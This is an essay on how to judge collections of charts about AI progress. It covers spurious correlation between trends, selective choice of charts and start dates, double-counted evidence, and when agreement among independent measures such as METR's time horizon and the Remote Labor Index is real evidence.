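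Unrelated lines can appear related even when they have no steady direction. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. A test that should have found a false relationship in 5 per cent of the pairs found one in about three quarters. When Granger and Newbold used five unrelated series to explain a sixth, the test found a false relationship 96 per cent of the time.

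More data would not have helped, because the problem gets worse as unrelated random walks get longer, according to teaching notes from Reed College. The problem also extends beyond the usual correlation coefficient. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) studies it for measures that use only the order of the values, and *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) studies it for a measure that also detects curved relationships.

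Granger and Newbold recommended comparing changes as well as levels. When they compared changes in the simulated pairs, the test was wrong only 8 per cent of the time. They also cited a study of real data on British consumer spending from 1947 to 1962. Its equation explained 99 per cent of the variation in the level of spending but none of the variation in the yearly changes.

For AI, this means asking whether models with unusually large increases in compute also show unusually large gains in capability. GPT-5 is a counterexample, since it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but scored 12 points higher on the ECI. One pair of models can't settle the question, because training methods changed too. Comparing changes also works poorly with these data, because the compute estimate for a secretive developer's model can be wrong by a factor of 31, far more than compute usually changes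 from one model to the next.

Comparing models that differ in compute and little else, as Ho and colleagues did with Meta's Llama models, gives better evidence that compute raises capability than two trend lines that rise together. Their results imply that ten times as much compute raises capability by about 70 per cent of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, though the estimate rests on only 12 models.

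Even when compute raises capability, the two graphs together can exaggerate how much. Investment pays for researchers and data as well as chips, so capability would rise alongside compute even if the extra chips contributed little. Rising capability also increases compute, because better models attract the money that pays for more of it.

### Which graphs people get to see

According to Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, the people who made TIME's benchmark chart first published a similar figure in 2021 to show how quickly AI outgrew its tests and to argue for tests that keep changing. Scientists and publications then used that figure to show that progress was accelerating. By 2023 its creators considered it "hopelessly outdated" and drew new plots with newer tests. *Plotting Progress in AI* mentions that models mastered GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, within a year,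 and mastered SuperGLUE, the replacement intended to last longer, even faster.

Replacing saturated tests makes sense, but a chart that includes only tests with room for improvement will almost always show steep lines. People also rarely plot tests on which every model scores zero, so the slope of such a chart depends partly on how its maker picks tests. Contextual AI found that lines for the newer, harder tests were slightly less steep than those for the older tests.

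An analyst who chooses graphs after seeing them can assemble a convincing collection even when progress has not sped up. Suppose the analyst follows ten unrelated series, and each has an even chance of looking faster than last year by luck alone. If the analyst picks four in advance, the chance that all four will look faster is 1 in 16. But if the analyst looks at all ten before choosing, the chance of finding at least four that look faster is 83 per cent.

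Start dates leave similar room for choice. Epoch AI's four growth rates start at four different dates, some for good reasons, and the choices don't all make progress look faster. Starting the ECI trend with reasoning models gives a higher rate, while starting the chip-sales trend in 2024 gives a lower one because it leaves out the 6× growth of 2023. But the rates then describe different periods, which makes them misleading when combined. Most of the compute growth came before the faster rise in capability, yet "Compute has grown 5× a year and capability 14 points a year" sounds like a cause and its effect.

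Some series also disappear between editions. In the comments on *Announcing Epoch's dashboard of key trends and figures*, a reader asks about a forecast that text for training would run out by 2040. The reply is that people at Epoch AI expected data to be a smaller obstacle than compute. The current dashboard has no data series, which may well be the right decision, but it leaves out an input with a visible limit. Readers can notice such changes in an ongoing dashboard, whereas a one-off article like TIME's has no earlier edition to compare it with.

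Finally, people share the most striking graphs. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Science Says AI Isn't as Smart as You (Think)* puts two charts side by side. The well-known one shows AI overtaking people at tasks such as reading comprehension and speech recognition. The other shows language models' average scores on harder tests, which make AI look less impressive even though they also improve steadily. Someone who follows AI mainly through social media is more likely to have seen the first chart.

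### A fast collection and a slow one

The evidence available in late 2026 is varied enough to support two opposite collections:

| Subject | Fast collection | Slow collection |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Up 5× a year since 2020 | GPT-6 Astra used 1.9 times as much as the previous record model, not the 6.5 times the trend implied |
| Chips | Capacity to run AI agents up 4.6× in a year | Growth in quarterly sales down from about 6× a year to 2.5× |
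| General capability | 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models, 6 for others | No new ECI record in July or August 2026 |
| Task length | METR's 50% horizon doubles every 3.6 months | 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents at work doubles about every 19 months |
| Difficult problems | 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath | No useful designs when METR asked for new AI evaluations |
| Work | Remote Labor Index up from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in 13 months | No large effect on GDP or employment |

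Every entry is accurate. If each favoured its own side by 3 to 1 and a reader multiplied the ratios, six entries would give 3⁶, or 729 to 1. Someone who saw only one collection, fast or slow, would be 99.9 per cent sure that its side was right about whether progress was fast.

The fast collection counts some evidence twice, because FrontierMath and METR's horizon are both part of the ECI. Its compute rate mostly describes the years before 2025. Its figure for running AI agents makes the supply of chips appear to grow faster than it does. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives growth of only 2.6× for the underlying computing capacity.

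The slow collection has the same faults. Chip sales limit how much compute developers can use for training, so its top two rows partly repeat the same evidence. The fall in chip-sales growth is measured from an exceptional year, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT, and sales are still more than doubling every year. The pause in ECI records covers two months chosen because no record was set in them, and GPT-6 Astra broke the record in September. The 19-month doubling time is a rough estimate that small changes in the data would alter a lot.

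Several entries also favour their side by much less than 3 to 1. An economy can take years to adopt a new technology, so seeing no large effect on GDP is nearly as likely if AI is improving quickly as if it is improving slowly. The high FrontierMath score is stronger evidence, because a model that had barely improved since 2024 would have had almost no chance of getting it.

Most of the rows don't conflict, but calling both collections evidence about "the speed of AI" makes them look more opposed than they are. Training compute can slow down while test scores rise quickly, and agents can improve at well-defined tasks while remaining poor at judging what research is worth doing. The slow collection contains no evidence that general test results have stopped improving, and the fast one doesn't show that the whole economy is changing quickly.

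### When agreement is real evidence

Collections still have value, and Levins (1966) makes the classic case for them in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. Every mathematical model of nature simplifies something, so a result might come from the simplification instead of from nature. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify different things, and summed up the idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Three such models all predicted that species in uncertain environments evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. Two ignored genetics and the third included a simple form of it, so leaving out genetics can't explain the result.

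Wimsatt calls results robust when different methods agree on them, and shows why they can be more reliable than any single measurement. If three methods each have a 20 per cent chance of being badly wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent.

The same work describes how agreement can mislead. Biologists had built a dozen models of group selection, in which whole groups of organisms compete, and almost all predicted that it would rarely matter in evolution. Michael Wade then found strong group selection in experiments with flour beetles. He went back to the models and identified five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model contained at least three of them, so the models' agreement was much weaker evidence than their number suggested.

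Different instruments can also share a fault. Stegenga and Menon describe the mesosome, a structure that biologists in the 1950s and 1960s reported seeing in bacteria under both light and electron microscopes, with samples prepared in several ways. Most scientists later concluded that it was an artefact, partly because of new preparation methods.

For AI, the equivalent of a shared preparation method would be training aimed at whatever tests measure. The most useful measures are therefore those that differ in their tasks, their scoring and their likely errors:

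| Measure | Result | How people score it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Doubles every 3.6 months | Mostly with automatic checks | Uncertain human times for long tasks |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in 13 months | Judges compare the work with a professional's | Developers can train on similar projects |
| METR's pilot with two Claude models | People worked about 1.8 times as fast with the newer model | By the human time needed for equal results | One task, easy to check |
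| Spotting AI-generated images | People's accuracy down from 71 to 54 per cent | US adults try to identify AI images | A different ability, already near chance |

An error in METR's human times could not have raised scores on the Remote Labor Index, and the preferences of the index's judges could not have made people faster in the pilot. Epoch AI's image result, published in December 2026, compares early Midjourney models with models released since 2025 and uses no language tasks or answer key. Together, these measures make it very unlikely that a fault in one type of test explains the recent gains.

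The agreement among the four measures is less informative about the exact pace. Scores on the Remote Labor Index and FrontierMath rose at almost the same rate in log-odds, but that is partly coincidence, since the same gain in ability moves scores on some tests more than on others. Three of the four measures also use well-defined tasks, which developers can prepare their models for, and at least two of them include Anthropic's models. The agreement is evidence of rapid improvement at clearly specified work, but it shows little about work that requires deciding what to do.

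Input series come closer to the ideal when their data come from different sources. The evidence that laboratories' computing power is growing several-fold a year comes partly from OpenAI's disclosed electrical power and partly from Anthropic's spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. All these figures depend on the same investment boom, so they are weak evidence of how long it will last. But electricity, chips and money are recorded separately, and all three records would have to be wrong for there to have been no growth.

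### Questions to ask about a collection

These questions apply equally to collections that make AI progress look fast and to those that make it look slow:

- Is the conclusion about inputs, test results or effects on work, and do the graphs measure the same thing?
- Which premises have several graphs behind them, and which have none?
- Which graphs use the same models, tests or spending, and did anyone calculate one series from another?
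- If one graph is wrong, would the same mistake make the others wrong too?
- When two lines rise together, is there an experiment, or at least a comparison of their changes, that links them?
- Did the author choose the graphs before seeing the results, and which ones have disappeared since the last edition?
- What growth rates would a single start date give?
- What would the graphs have looked like if the conclusion were false?
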